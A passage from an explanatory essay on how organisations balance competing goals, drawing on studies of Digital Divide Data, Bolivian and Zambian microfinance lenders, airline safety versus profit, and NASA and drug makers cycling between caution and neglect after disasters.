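Digital Divide Data, the data-entry business that shifted from social work to commerce and back, had no regulator to define its purpose. Smith and Besharov studied its first ten years through 34 interviews, visits to Cambodia, board meetings and more than 3,000 documents. They concluded that its leaders kept both missions by repeatedly changing what each one meant in practice, within limits set by what they call guardrails. A guardrail is a person, structure or outside relationship that represents one of the missions, such as a board member from business, a separate set of accounts, or a foundation that pays only for social work.

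In the early years the leaders hoped to open offices in poor villages, an idea they called their "thatched hut dream". They also gave priority to the most disadvantaged applicants, including women rescued from sex trafficking, whatever their skills. In October 2004 a new board member, who managed a large business, examined the finances and warned that the organisation would run out of cash within three months.

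The board responded by debating what the organisation's social mission meant. At a meeting in March 2005 it considered five versions, including helping the most disadvantaged and creating rural jobs. After four hours it agreed that the main aim was a sustainable business that created opportunities for disadvantaged people. The organisation never opened a village office. In 2007 it began to recruit through a nonprofit that gave school pupils aptitude tests and checked how poor they were, with questions such as how many sheep and goats their families kept. This made it easier to find recruits who were both capable and poor.

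Other guardrails pushed the organisation back towards its social mission. In 2005 the leaders asked one general manager to resign for repeatedly putting efficiency ahead of staff development. That year they also set separate three-year targets for the business and the social mission, and they later made a full-time director responsible for the social measures. When the board reviewed the targets in 2008, sales covered operating costs, but the organisation had made little progress in spreading its model. Board members called for wider social impact, and the Skoll Foundation gave $1 million specifically for that. The leaders later opened an office in Kenya, where they saw greater need, rather than in India, where a longtime business partner could have helped them.

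Smith and Besharov think guardrails work only if leaders see the two missions as conflicting but dependent on each other. Otherwise the people who represent each mission may become hostile camps, as at the Atlanta Symphony Orchestra. Some microfinance banks tried to avoid this by hiring people with no experience in either banking or social work. Digital Divide Data hired from both backgrounds, but the leaders who stayed valued both missions.

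Smith and Besharov also argue that each swing was shorter and less extreme than the last, as the leaders learned to notice imbalance sooner. Three swings are weak evidence, particularly because the last one ended in the same year as their detailed data collection.

### Rivals who keep working together

The two logics can also survive when different people hold them. Trish Reay and Bob Hinings studied this in *Managing the Rivalry of Competing Institutional Logics* (2009), a qualitative case study of health care in Alberta, Canada. In the 1990s the provincial government reorganised the system under regional health authorities and told them to run it more like a business. Doctors still believed that professional judgement and the doctor-patient relationship should guide care, and neither logic displaced the other.

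Reay and Hinings found that doctors and managers coped through four working arrangements. They kept medical decisions separate from the authorities' other decisions. Managers sought doctors' advice informally. The two groups joined forces against the provincial government when it suited both, and they tried out new forms of care together at experimental sites. Neither group had to adopt the other's values, and working together helped each keep its own identity.

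The leaders of Digital Divide Data had to share a commitment to both missions. In Alberta, it was enough that doctors and managers needed each other. Managers could not provide health care without doctors, so the doctors could defend their logic even though the government favoured the other one. Mutual dependence is less likely to protect a goal if the organisation could easily replace its supporters.

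### Survivors and slow capture

The main objection to all this research is that it concentrates on organisations that lasted. The four French companies had each survived more than 11 years and were larger than average for their field. Smith and Besharov chose Digital Divide Data because it was unusually successful, and they acknowledge that many other hybrids drift towards one mission or waver between success and failure.

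Suppose 100 organisations start with two goals and only 20 still pursue both after ten years. A researcher studies those 20, finds that 16 have guardrails, and concludes that guardrails preserve both goals. But if 64 of the other 80 also had guardrails, the proportion is 80 per cent in both groups, and organisations with guardrails were no more likely to keep both goals than those without.

Mair, Mayer and Lutz (2015), in *Navigating Institutional Plurality*, surveyed 70 social enterprises and found two types, those that used methods such as selective coupling and those that gave priority to a single logic. So an organisation that combines two logics does not necessarily balance them. However, a survey of existing enterprises leaves out the ones that closed.

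The researchers may also have mistaken slow capture for balance. Digital Divide Data went from hiring the most disadvantaged people to hiring disadvantaged people who could help the business succeed. Its leaders saw this as a better interpretation of the mission, but a sceptic could say that they had narrowed the mission to suit the business. In France in 2008, younger professionals who were closer to the commercial logic won a fierce election against the social workers who had led the national federation of these companies since its founding. Pache and Santos cite the election as evidence that the two logics were still competing after 30 years, but it could equally have been a late stage in the victory of one of them.

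Defenders of these studies can rightly reply to the first half of the objection that a handful of survivors is enough to show that two goals can last together and to suggest how, though not to show how often. One of the two researchers also followed Digital Divide Data from its beginning, before anyone knew that it would succeed, and much of the evidence comes from documents written at the time. That researcher was a friend of the founder, though, and may have interpreted the evidence generously as a result.

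The case against slow capture is weaker, but the return to social work after 2008 gives it some support. If the business goal had taken over, a review that found a healthy business and disappointing social results should not have changed the organisation's direction. The leaders' choice of Kenya over India also suggests that they would accept a harder commercial task for the sake of the mission.

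Better evidence would come from following a whole group of organisations from their founding, including those that close, sell out or drop a goal. Researchers would need to measure each goal by a standard that the organisation could not rewrite. They would also need to measure the goals separately because, as Shepherd and colleagues point out, an organisation weakly committed to both goals can look as balanced as one strongly committed to both.

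For the French companies, one such measure would be the share of recruits who really needed help to find work. An expert told Pache and Santos that every company had occasionally hired people who did not, and that this would become a real problem if a company did it systematically. If the goals are in balance, the share might fall when money is short but should recover afterwards. Under slow capture, it would fall in each bad year and stay down, and managers would justify each fall with a new definition of need.

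A change of leader would be another test. When Digital Divide Data hired a former corporate executive as president in 2015, its leaders wrote down the social limits the new president had to work within. They also created two senior posts to protect the social mission. But the founder was still chief executive when Smith and Besharov wrote, so nobody had yet seen whether those limits would restrain a leader who wanted to remove them.

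## Microfinance banks in Bolivia: lending to the poor and making a profit

Digital Divide Data maintained its two missions partly by hiring people from both business and social work. When the Bolivian bank BancoSol did the same in the 1990s, its staff fought until the bank could hardly operate. A rival, Caja Los Andes, hired people with no background in either field, and its approach lasted better.

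Both were microfinance banks, which make small loans to people ordinary banks turn away, such as market traders, and charge enough interest to cover their costs. The idea appealed to reformers because the people such a bank is meant to help are also its customers. An additional loan can therefore both bring in revenue and serve the mission, as Julie Battilana and three co-authors point out in an article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

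The two goals conflict over loan size. A lender has to visit the borrower, fill in the forms and collect the payments whether the loan is large or small. Suppose this work costs $40 a year. To cover it, the lender has to charge 20 per cent interest on a loan of $200, but only 4 per cent on a loan of $1,000. A lender that wants a profit therefore has a reason to look for people who can borrow $1,000, and they are usually less poor.

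### Social workers, bankers and beginners

BancoSol grew out of PRODEM, a nonprofit that could not meet the demand for loans with the money donors gave it. In February 1992 PRODEM moved its urban lending into a new commercial bank, which could raise money from investors and savers. On a page published by the United Nations finance network UNEP FI, BancoSol describes itself as the world's first regulated microfinance bank.

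No profession had trained people to lend to the poor at a profit. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor* describes how BancoSol hired radical social workers who had never expected to work in a bank, and bankers who had never expected to hold meetings in a crowded public market. Its first chief executive, Francisco Otero, planned on "converting social workers into bankers and bankers into social workers". Instead, the two groups came to resent each other, and training did not resolve this. They saw borrowers differently, since social workers were used to beneficiaries and bankers to paying customers.

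Caja Los Andes, which grew out of the nonprofit Procrédito, opened three years after BancoSol, and its managers had seen what went wrong there. They hired university graduates with almost no work experience and trained them as microfinance loan officers. They also tied officers' pay to the number and quality of their loans. This way of hiring slowed growth at first, but it proved more sustainable, and BancoSol later adopted a similar approach.

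Battilana and Silvia Dorado used the two banks in *Building sustainable hybrid organizations* (2010) to argue that a new kind of hybrid needs a common identity that balances its two logics. The main early tools for building this identity are hiring and socialisation, the process by which recruits learn an organisation's values and habits.

Suppose a trader who has repaid two loans asks for a bigger one after a bad month. A former social worker may see somebody in need, while a former banker may see a poor risk. If they belong to rival camps, they soon end up arguing about who should run the bank. Officers who learned the job together can disagree about the trader without starting that larger argument. A bank could also avoid this conflict by hiring only bankers or only social workers, but Battilana and her co-authors warn that staff from a single field tend to return to its habits, which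 makes mission drift more likely.

Hiring beginners is riskier than this account suggests. A former social worker can judge the bank by an outside standard and may speak up if it seems to be abandoning the poor, whereas a graduate who learned everything from the bank has only the bank's standard. If the managers who run the training come to favour profit, their recruits may follow without noticing, and the lack of conflict will make it look as if the bank is still balancing its two goals.

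It is similarly unclear whether the measure of loan quality in Los Andes's pay scheme kept the social mission first, as its designers intended. If quality meant repayment, a loan would count as a success even if the borrower sold the family's cow to pay an instalment. According to FinDev Gateway's summary of *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations*, hiring and socialisation can only partly reduce the tension between the two logics.

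### What else differed between the two banks

BancoSol and Los Andes also lent in different ways, as *Lending Technologies, Competition, and Consolidation in the Market for Microfinance in Bolivia* (2003) describes.

| | BancoSol | Caja Los Andes |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 1992 | 1995 |
| Early recruits | Experienced social workers and bankers | Graduates with almost no work experience |
| Loan contract | The same for everyone | Fitted to each borrower |
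| Checks on borrowers | No individual screening | Screening of every borrower |
| Protection against default | Members of a group answer for each other's debts | Monitoring, and collateral that an ordinary bank might refuse |

This difference could have mattered a great deal once commercial lenders, most of them banks, entered Bolivian microfinance during the 1990s. *Banking on Competition* (2025) warns that intense rivalry can leave borrowers with too much debt, because new lenders chase market share and ignore the harm they do to other lenders. Loan officers at Los Andes examined each applicant, so they had some chance of spotting debts to other lenders. At BancoSol, a careful borrower might have had to cover the repayments of a neighbour who had borrowed from several lenders. The careful borrower could now leave for a rival that offered individual loans.

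BancoSol later recovered, but the history of the two banks cannot show how much of the recovery came from the change in hiring. *Banco Solidario S.A* (2005) reports that BancoSol's performance had worsened by the middle of 2000, for reasons both inside and outside the bank. In 2004 it was rated the best institution in the Bolivian financial system. The change in hiring may have helped, but the same paper credits a recovery strategy that BancoSol's managers carried out.

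Which hiring policy looks better also depends on when the lenders are compared. Early on, hiring experienced people would have looked better, because Los Andes was growing slowly. A proper test would compare many lenders that make the same kind of loan but recruit differently, and record how many poor people each serves as well as whether it survives.

### Why loan size is a disputed sign of drift

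A bank whose staff get on well may still be shifting its lending away from the poor. Researchers often check for this by looking at the average loan size, assuming that poorer people borrow less. Lenders already record loan sizes, whereas measuring how poor their borrowers are requires a household survey.

BancoSol's average loan rose early on, which counts as mission drift by this measure. *BancoSol: The Challenge of Growth for Microfinance Organizations* (1996) examined why the loans had grown and concluded that the bank had not drifted from its mission. As the bank grew, it earned less on its assets and paid more for its funds, which together took 13 percentage points off its operating margin. It made up the loss by cutting its operating costs relative to its assets, and larger loans contributed to that.

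Both readings are possible because very different policies can produce nearly the same average. Suppose three lenders each start with 1,000 poor borrowers who owe $200 apiece.

| What the lender does | Original borrowers | New, better-off borrowers | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every loan as the borrowers' businesses grow | 1,000 | 0 | $400 |
| Keeps every borrower and adds 200 shopkeepers who borrow $1,400 each | 1,000 | 200 | $400 |
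| Replaces 200 of the borrowers with 200 shopkeepers who borrow $1,400 each | 800 | 200 | $440 |

Only the lender in the last row has dropped any borrowers, yet its average loan is just $40 larger than the others'. The shopkeepers in the middle row may even help to pay for the small loans.

Average loan size can mislead in the other direction too. If a commercial bank takes the customers who have outgrown small loans, the original lender's average falls even though it has reached no poorer clients. A lender can also keep its loans small and raise its interest rates, which Battilana and her co-authors count as another form of drift. The number of poor borrowers and the price they pay for loans would be better evidence than average loan size.

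### Evidence from many lenders

In *Financial Performance and Outreach* (2007), Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch compared 124 lenders in 49 countries on profits, repayment, average loan size and the share of loans that went to women. Among lenders that made individual loans, those that covered their costs tended to make smaller loans and lend more to women, the opposite of what the capture argument predicts. But bigger lenders tended to make larger loans and lend less to women, as did older individual lenders.

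The second pattern could mean that lenders drift towards better-off clients as they grow. It could equally mean that lenders founded earlier, or with more ambitious plans, had always served such clients. A comparison between lenders cannot show which explanation is right, because it does not follow any lender over time.

In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm followed externally rated lenders in many countries, using 11 years of data. They checked whether average loans were growing and whether lenders were moving towards individual loans, city customers and men. They found no rise in the average loan across the industry and no general move towards individual or urban lending. However, higher profits and higher costs tended to go with larger loans, and they concluded that lenders who want to keep serving the poor should concentrate on cutting costs.

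This counts against the idea that commercial pressure pushes every microfinance lender away from the poor. It doesn't rule out capture at particular lenders, since some may have moved away from the poor while others moved towards them. Lenders that seek a rating may also be better run than the rest. The link with costs is probably the most useful finding, because it fits the arithmetic of a small loan. A lender that cuts its handling cost from $40 to $20 can serve the $200 borrower at half the interest, and has less reason to seek richer borrowers.

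### A Zambian lender that lost both goals

In *The Failure of Hybrid Organizations*, Siwale, Kimmitt and Amankwah-Amoah (2021) studied the Christian Enterprise Trust of Zambia (CETZAM), a lender that collapsed. They held 20 interviews with 12 people, half of them insiders. Some took place in 2015, when CETZAM was in deep crisis, and others after the central bank took it over in May 2016. They divided its history into three phases.

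In the first stage, which began in 1995, CETZAM was a charity funded by donors. It opened 12 branches in less than five years and had more than 16,000 active clients by the end of 2002. It lent mostly to groups, mainly of women. When too many loans went bad, donors supplied more money, and one senior officer recalled that staff would "even forget about the bad loans we had not collected". The mission had captured the organisation at this stage, since running out of money had no lasting consequences.

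The second phase began with a 2006 law that allowed such charities to become companies. CETZAM's trustees became its shareholders and turned down a donor's offer to buy them out. They rented luxurious offices and borrowed from commercial lenders, but many staff and even some board members still expected donors to rescue them. The same officer said that hiring newcomers achieved little "as long as you leave even just two old ones" to teach them the old ways. That supports Battilana and Dorado's emphasis on socialisation, and suggests that changing staff habits later is much harder than choosing them at the start.

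In the third phase, CETZAM tried to become a proper bank. It won permission to take deposits in 2010 and opened a smart branch that was empty most of the time. In 2011 it paid a large dividend, partly because a stock exchange listing required a record of dividends and partly because shareholders pressed for the money. It made a profit of only $236,363 in 2012, and its next annual report showed a loss of $2.8 million. CETZAM closed rural branches and sought salaried employees and businesses that wanted larger loans. By the end of 2013, over 40 per cent of its loan book was non-performing.

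CETZAM's leaders gave up much of the mission and got no lasting profit in return. They took on the outward signs of a commercial bank, such as the offices and the dividend, but neglected to collect loans and control costs. In the end the organisation served neither goal and broke down, although the closed rural branches alone would have suggested capture by profit.

Siwale and colleagues cite CETZAM as evidence against theories that recommend flexibility, because its leaders had adapted readily to whatever donors, regulators and investors wanted. Smith and Besharov could reply that their theory also requires guardrails, and that CETZAM lost one when it broke with the donor that had supervised it. A former shareholder told Siwale's team that losing this "big brother" oversight had huge consequences.

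Managers blamed an interest rate cap that the authorities introduced in 2013, and the central bank later acknowledged that caps had devastated the sector. Caps do the most damage to lenders that make the smallest loans, because they have to charge the highest rates. But CETZAM had already paid the dividend and taken on heavy debts before the cap.

### Lenders that rank their goals

CETZAM's staff and owners never agreed on which goal should serve the other. Pinz, Englert and Helmig (2024), in *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations*, studied 14 nonprofit lenders, seven in Peru and seven in Bolivia, that had explicitly settled this question. In interviews in early 2014, managers described income as a means to improve their clients' lives. Pinz and colleagues argue that this ranking of goals, built into each lender's culture, made the two logics compatible. They therefore class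 the lenders as aligned hybrids, the type in which Besharov and Smith expect little conflict.

The ranking affected how the lenders worked. Loan officers talked to applicants and their neighbours and friends, and could refuse a loan that seemed likely to do harm. Some lenders paid out loans in stages. One manager described a client who borrows $1,000 but needs fertiliser in three weeks and herbicide in two months. If the lender hands over everything at once and the family has nothing to eat, the money will go on food. Paying in stages makes the crop more likely to succeed, and therefore the loan more likely to be repaid.

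The two goals agree in examples like this, so these examples don't test the ranking. A remote village where every loan loses money would be a harder case. A lender that literally put the mission first would keep lending there until it went bankrupt. The managers described something closer to a minimum threshold, where the lender must cover its costs and then does as much good as it can. Even that threshold seems to have been loose. Pinz and colleagues write that 13 of the 14 lenders covered their costs, but their table lists three that did not.

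They also picked successful lenders, because information on failures was hard to get, so they cannot show that ranking the goals prevents failure. Nonprofits have no shareholders expecting dividends, so it is easier for them to treat profit as a means than it was for BancoSol.

The survey of 70 social enterprises by Mair and colleagues suggests another way to read the ranking. A lender that puts its mission first looks like one of their "conforming" hybrids, which favour a single logic, rather than a "dissenting" one, which combines several. Pinz and colleagues, by contrast, see both logics as central to such a lender. Mair and colleagues speculate that some enterprises adopt a double mission only for show. To find out whether a particular lender has done so, a researcher would have to look at the loans it made when pursuing its mission was expensive.

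### Which goal gave way

BancoSol's mission was to make small loans to people with little to offer as security, but to make a profit it needed loans large enough to cover the cost of making and funding them. Loan officers decided most of these conflicts one applicant at a time, and managers who answered to shareholders set the officers' rules and pay.

In the first years neither goal displaced the other, and conflict among staff nearly caused the bank to break down. The bank may also have compromised its mission somewhat. Its average loan rose, which may have excluded some of the poorest applicants, though loan sizes alone are not enough to tell. Los Andes instead gave up early growth, which set back both goals because a smaller lender reaches fewer poor people and earns less.

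The business recovered. By March 2026 BancoSol had more than 4,400 employees, the most of any company in Bolivia's private financial system, according to the Global Alliance for Banking on Values' *BancoSol certified Top Employer 2026 for second consecutive year* (2026). The bank says it serves more than a million small entrepreneurs. It also teaches clients basic business skills and sponsors an orchestra for their children, according to Triodos Investment Management's *History of BancoSol*, though neither activity requires it to turn down a profitable customer.

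BancoSol is probably a case of compromise, perhaps with a tilt towards borrowers who are poor but not the poorest. Its commercial side cannot drop the mission, because small borrowers are the bank's main source of income. This protects people who can repay a loan at a rate that covers its cost, but not those who can't, to whom a change in the bank's priorities would matter most.

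## Airlines and drug makers: how attention moves between safety and profit

Airlines depend on their passengers much as BancoSol depends on its small borrowers, but passengers can't see how often an airline services its engines. An airline can save money on maintenance for years before anything goes wrong. The law sets a minimum safety standard, the owners expect a profit, and managers decide how far to exceed the minimum.

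Safety and profit are compatible in the long run, since crashes are expensive, but they conflict in any one year. Frequent maintenance, experienced crews, training and newer aircraft all cost money now and pay off by preventing accidents later. Airlines are convenient to study because American carriers, even privately owned ones, have to disclose their finances, and a federal agency records their accidents.

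### Selling aircraft after a crash

After a crash, an airline can sell aircraft of a model it no longer trusts and buy ones with a better record. This is expensive, because it may have to sell at a discount and buy at a premium. Yet Gaba and Greve (2019), in *Safe or Profitable?*, found that poor airlines do it more readily than rich ones.

Researchers took records of aircraft sales and purchases by passenger airlines worldwide from airfleets.net and counted hull losses, accidents that leave an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55 per cent after a hull loss, and those with high profits by 29 per cent. An airline that would normally sell 20 aircraft would therefore sell 31 if its profits were low and about 26 if they were high. Among airlines with below-average safety records, the less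 profitable ones were 50 per cent more likely to sell, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*.

Gaba and Greve had predicted this result. In their theory, managers who miss their targets begin to fear that the firm will fail, and they react most strongly to the goal they think matters more for its survival, which at an airline is safety. A poor airline may not survive a scandal that a rich one could, so low profits make its managers more responsive to a crash. By the same reasoning, Gaba and Greve expected few airlines to cancel orders for the Boeing 737 Max after its two fatal crashes, because its biggest customers, such as Southwest and Ryanair, were very profitable.

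The sales figures could have other explanations. A crash may frighten passengers away, and a poor airline may then sell aircraft because it needs the cash. Gaba and Greve also found that less profitable airlines were more inclined to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was at its worst, so managers may have been protecting the airline's reputation as much as its passengers. A sale also may not remove the risk to passengers, because another airline may fly the same aircraft.

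It is also unclear how much a crash threatens an airline's survival. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) reviews earlier estimates of the damage. One study found that a crash reduced an airline's market value by an average of 1 per cent, and another found a loss of about 2.5 per cent when the airline seemed to be at fault. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, airlines that flew DC-10s gained market share. These figures suggest that the market gives a typical airline only a modest reason to avoid crashes. They don't refute Gaba and Greve, whose theory concerns what managers fear, and an average could hide a few weak airlines that a crash would put out of business.

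### Profits and accident rates

Selling distrusted aircraft does not make poor airlines safer overall. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied the accidents of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose assumed that every flight has a small chance of an accident, which depends on the airline's finances and operating conditions:

expected accidents = flights × e^(b × last year's operating margin + other factors)

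The operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident also reduces profits in the year it happens. The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights and the year.

Rose estimated b at about −0.97. This means that an airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation in the sample) would have an accident rate about 7 per cent lower, or 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of the early-1980s average of 3.42.

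When Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years, the effect became larger. The same airline tended to have more accidents after a financially bad year than after a good one. Some airlines may have managers who are better at both making money and preventing accidents, but that can't easily explain this pattern unless the quality of an airline's managers also changed.

The link between profits and accidents seemed strongest at the smaller airlines in the sample and was unclear at the largest. Accidents are so rare that this difference could be due to chance, so Rose also examined incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents. Higher profits went with more reported incidents at large airlines, although reporting depends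 partly on the airline, and a careful one may report more. Rose suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, which would give managers there less freedom to cut safety spending.

Later research mostly supports the link between low profits and accidents. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, found it again with more data from after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978. Using monthly data for the whole American industry, Stamolampros found that accidents and incidents increased with fuel prices, short-term interest rates and stock market volatility.

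Stamolampros then compared two explanations for this. Managers might cut safety spending when money is tight, or a bad economy might make staff anxious and prone to mistakes. The study used safety violations as a sign of managers' decisions and online reviews by airline employees as a sign of morale. The results favoured the spending explanation, though neither measure is very direct. For example, a tired mechanic can also cause a violation.

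Peter Madsen, who studies risk-taking in organisations, found a different pattern at 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accident risk was highest when an airline was close to its profit target, and fell by 7 per cent for every 10 per cent that its results were above or below the target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Madsen studied 915 accidents, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane, and found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

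Madsen attributes this to people taking risks to reach a goal, often without realising it. An airline slightly short of its target might reach it by putting off some maintenance. An airline far ahead of its target doesn't need to do this, and one far behind would miss the target even if it did.

### Board decisions and daily savings

Rose and Madsen partly agree. Suppose an airline's profits fall from well above its target to the target itself, and then far below it.

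| Fall in profits | Accident risk according to Rose | Accident risk according to Madsen | Sales of distrusted aircraft after a crash, according to Gaba and Greve |
|---|---|---|---|
| From well above the target to the target | Rises | Rises | Increase |
| From the target to far below it | Rises | Falls | Increase |

The two studies of accidents disagree only about whether risk falls again once profits drop below target. Rose's formula allows risk to move in only one direction as profits fall, so it could not have shown a peak in the middle. If Rose's airlines were mostly at or above their targets, the two studies could be describing the same pattern. They also cover different periods, which might explain the difference. Rose deposited the data in a research archive, so researchers could check whether Madsen's curve fits them.

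Gaba and Greve do not contradict either study, because they measured how airlines respond to a crash rather than how many crashes airlines have. In INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, Greve suggests how a less profitable airline could be both more responsive and more dangerous. Senior executives, who are responsible for the firm's survival, decide which aircraft to own and know how that choice affects safety. Managers further down make many smaller decisions and may not fully understand how these affect safety.

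A loss-making airline might, for example, sell a dozen aircraft of a model that has just crashed. In the same year, it might tell a maintenance manager to cut spending by 5 per cent, and the manager might put off inspections that the rules don't require. The board has then chosen safety at considerable expense, while the manager has put profit first, perhaps without anyone noticing. As in the two-task model, the manager's savings are easy to measure but the added risk isn't. Greve thinks executives may even suspect that such savings are making the airline less safe, and replace aircraft partly to compensate.

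This explanation is plausible, but none of the three studies followed both kinds of decision inside the same airline. If the explanation is right, someone who judged an airline by its board's decisions would overestimate how often the airline puts safety ahead of profit.

### From Challenger to Columbia

The airline studies compare rich airlines with poor ones. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, instead studied how one organisation's priorities change over time. They developed their theory from two accidents at NASA, which does not seek profit but is under pressure to keep to its launch schedule and budget.

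The space shuttle Challenger exploded soon after lift-off in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Some people had worried about a faulty seal, but NASA launched without taking their views into account. It responded to the disaster by hiring more safety staff, raising their status and strengthening its safety procedures. Then deadlines and costs gradually became more important again, as Polidoro describes in UT Austin News' *On Challenger Anniversary, We Need to do Better Remembering Lessons* (2016).

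NASA flew 87 shuttle missions after the Challenger disaster before Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off during the launch and damaged the shuttle's heat protection. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, very different from the one that had failed in 1986, but it found "the vestiges of a once robust systems safety program". In a passage that the Center for Public Integrity quotes, the board listed practices from the time of Challenger that had returned, including schedule pressure and "a silent safety program".

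Polidoro gives several reasons why organisations forget. After a disaster, politicians, regulators and journalists demand changes but soon move on to other problems. Staff leave and new executives arrive. Each year without an accident makes the remaining dangers seem more normal. Foam had struck shuttles before without destroying one, which managers could take as evidence that foam strikes were harmless.

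Two accidents are too few to establish a cycle, and other accounts of NASA describe steady progress. *Out of this world* (2025), an article about what surgeons could learn from the agency, describes a "progressive transformation" from reacting to accidents to preventing them. That may be true of the years since Columbia, but it is hard to reconcile with the years before.

### Drug makers after a serious error

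Haunschild and her colleagues then tested their theory on every drug company that introduced an approved drug in the United States from 1997 to 2004. They counted three events as serious errors: withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to win Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a new drug, and having to add a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, to a drug's label. Of the 146 companies, 48 had at least one, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*.

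The researchers measured drug makers' attention to safety by the amount of drug testing and the number of scientific articles connected to new clinical trials, and their attention to innovation by patent applications. After a serious error, companies did more testing and published more such articles, but applied for significantly fewer patents. The effect on safety weakened over time, which left room for other activities that led to new errors.

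The fall in patents matters to patients as well as shareholders, because a company that stops looking for new drugs may miss one that would have saved lives. Failing to develop a useful drug can harm patients, as selling a dangerous one can, but it rarely causes a scandal. A serious error may therefore push a company too far towards caution for a while.

The measures are open to doubt, though. If the FDA refuses to approve a drug, the company may run more trials simply to get it approved, which serves profit as well as safety. The extra testing would end once the FDA made its decision, which would look like forgetting. A company that had to withdraw a profitable drug may also apply for fewer patents because it has less money for research. The study would be more convincing if the same pattern held for withdrawals alone and for companies that lost little income.

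Liu and Triantis later turned the theory into a computer simulation in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*. In their model, a serious error increases a company's attention to safety. That attention builds knowledge of how to avoid errors, which makes another error less likely. But without new errors, attention declines, and eventually so does the knowledge. If the increase in attention shrank by a tenth each month, 28 per cent of it would remain after a year and 8 per cent after two.

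Liu and Triantis used no new data, so their simulation is not a replication. The simulation shows that the theory can produce a cycle, but not that real companies go through one. A stronger test would follow drug companies after 2004, or repeat the study in an industry where the regulator does not order extra testing after an error.

### Alternation, or capture that disasters interrupt

Put to the airlines, the drug makers and NASA, the four questions have different answers.

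| Question | Airlines | Drug makers | NASA between the two accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did each goal require? | Replacing distrusted aircraft and paying for maintenance, or keeping costs down | Testing drugs more, or developing new ones | Time to investigate faults, or launches on schedule and within budget |
| Who decided? | Executives for the fleet, and managers below them for daily spending | Company managers, within limits set by the FDA | Shuttle managers, under pressure over budgets and deadlines |
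| Which goal gave way, and what was lost? | Profit in fleet sales after a crash, and probably some safety in daily spending | Patents after an error, and safety effort as time passed | Safety, and eventually seven lives |
| Did that goal recover? | Accident rates tended to improve when profits did | Safety effort rose again after a serious error | Only after a second disaster |

Polidoro says that organisations manage the two goals "by oscillating between them" and that "there has to be a compromise". But these organisations were at best alternating between the goals, because a compromise requires both to count in the same decision. Attention to safety might look like a compromise when averaged over 20 years, but the risk on any one flight depends on how careful the organisation is at the time. NASA's caution in the late 1980s did little to protect the Columbia crew in 2003.

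Whether these organisations were really alternating between goals depends partly on what makes them change direction. Digital Divide Data returned to its social mission without a disaster, after its board reviewed disappointing results. NASA and the drug companies seem to have turned towards safety only after a serious error, then turned back simply as time passed. This suggests that they normally pursue their other goal and that disasters only interrupt that pursuit.

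It also matters whether any of the safety gains last. Suppose a disaster leads an organisation to increase its safety staff from 100 to 200. If the number later settles at 150 and the next disaster raises it to 250, the organisation is learning, even though each increase partly fades. If it falls back to 100 every time, disasters have no lasting effect. In one version of Liu and Triantis's simulation, the swings shrink and the company ends up with slightly more knowledge than it started with. The investigators' remark about "vestiges" suggests that NASA kept rather little of what it had gained.

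On this evidence, NASA before Columbia comes closest to capture. It still had a safety programme, but a "silent" one that did little to restrain the launch schedule. The drug makers seem instead to have alternated between safety and profit, because meeting safety requirements could still cost them a lot of money between errors. The FDA required trials before it approved a drug, and could refuse approval afterwards. Airlines also have to meet legal standards in good years and bad. In both industries, regulators keep safety from falling below a minimum, and managers vary their effort above it. If the regulator were weak, the same swings could become capture.

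### When the first serious error cannot be undone

An organisation can learn from disasters only if it and the people it might harm survive them. Suppose a company has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error in the year after its last one, and that as attention fades the chance rises by one percentage point a year, to 10 per cent in the tenth year. Its chance of at least one serious error over the ten years is 43 per cent. If it had stayed as careful as in the first year, the chance would have been just under 10 per cent.

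When the harm is limited, the next error restores the company's caution and the cycle starts again. When the first error could be irreversible, there may be nobody left to learn from it, or nothing left to protect, so the organisation would have to be careful before it had a disaster of its own. A good safety record also makes this harder, since in Liu and Triantis's simulation, companies that put safety first had fewer errors and therefore learned less from failure.

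The drug study offers some hope because it counts refusals by the FDA among serious errors. A refusal can cost a company a great deal of money before the drug reaches the market. If refusals have the same effect as withdrawals, a strict regulator could keep companies careful without waiting for patients to die. However, Haunschild and colleagues combined the different kinds of error, so their main result does not show whether refusals work as well.

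The Columbia investigators had "no confidence" that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone could keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. They recommended an independent engineering authority so that engineers could judge technical risks without also having to meet the launch schedule. This should help most in years without accidents, provided that the people who want to launch cannot cut the authority's budget or overrule it.

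An organisation can also treat a narrow escape as if it had been a disaster. In 2026 NASA classed the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although the two astronauts eventually came home safely in a different spacecraft. More than four months later, NASA and Boeing still had no firm date for the next flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

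## American regulators told to promote the industries they police

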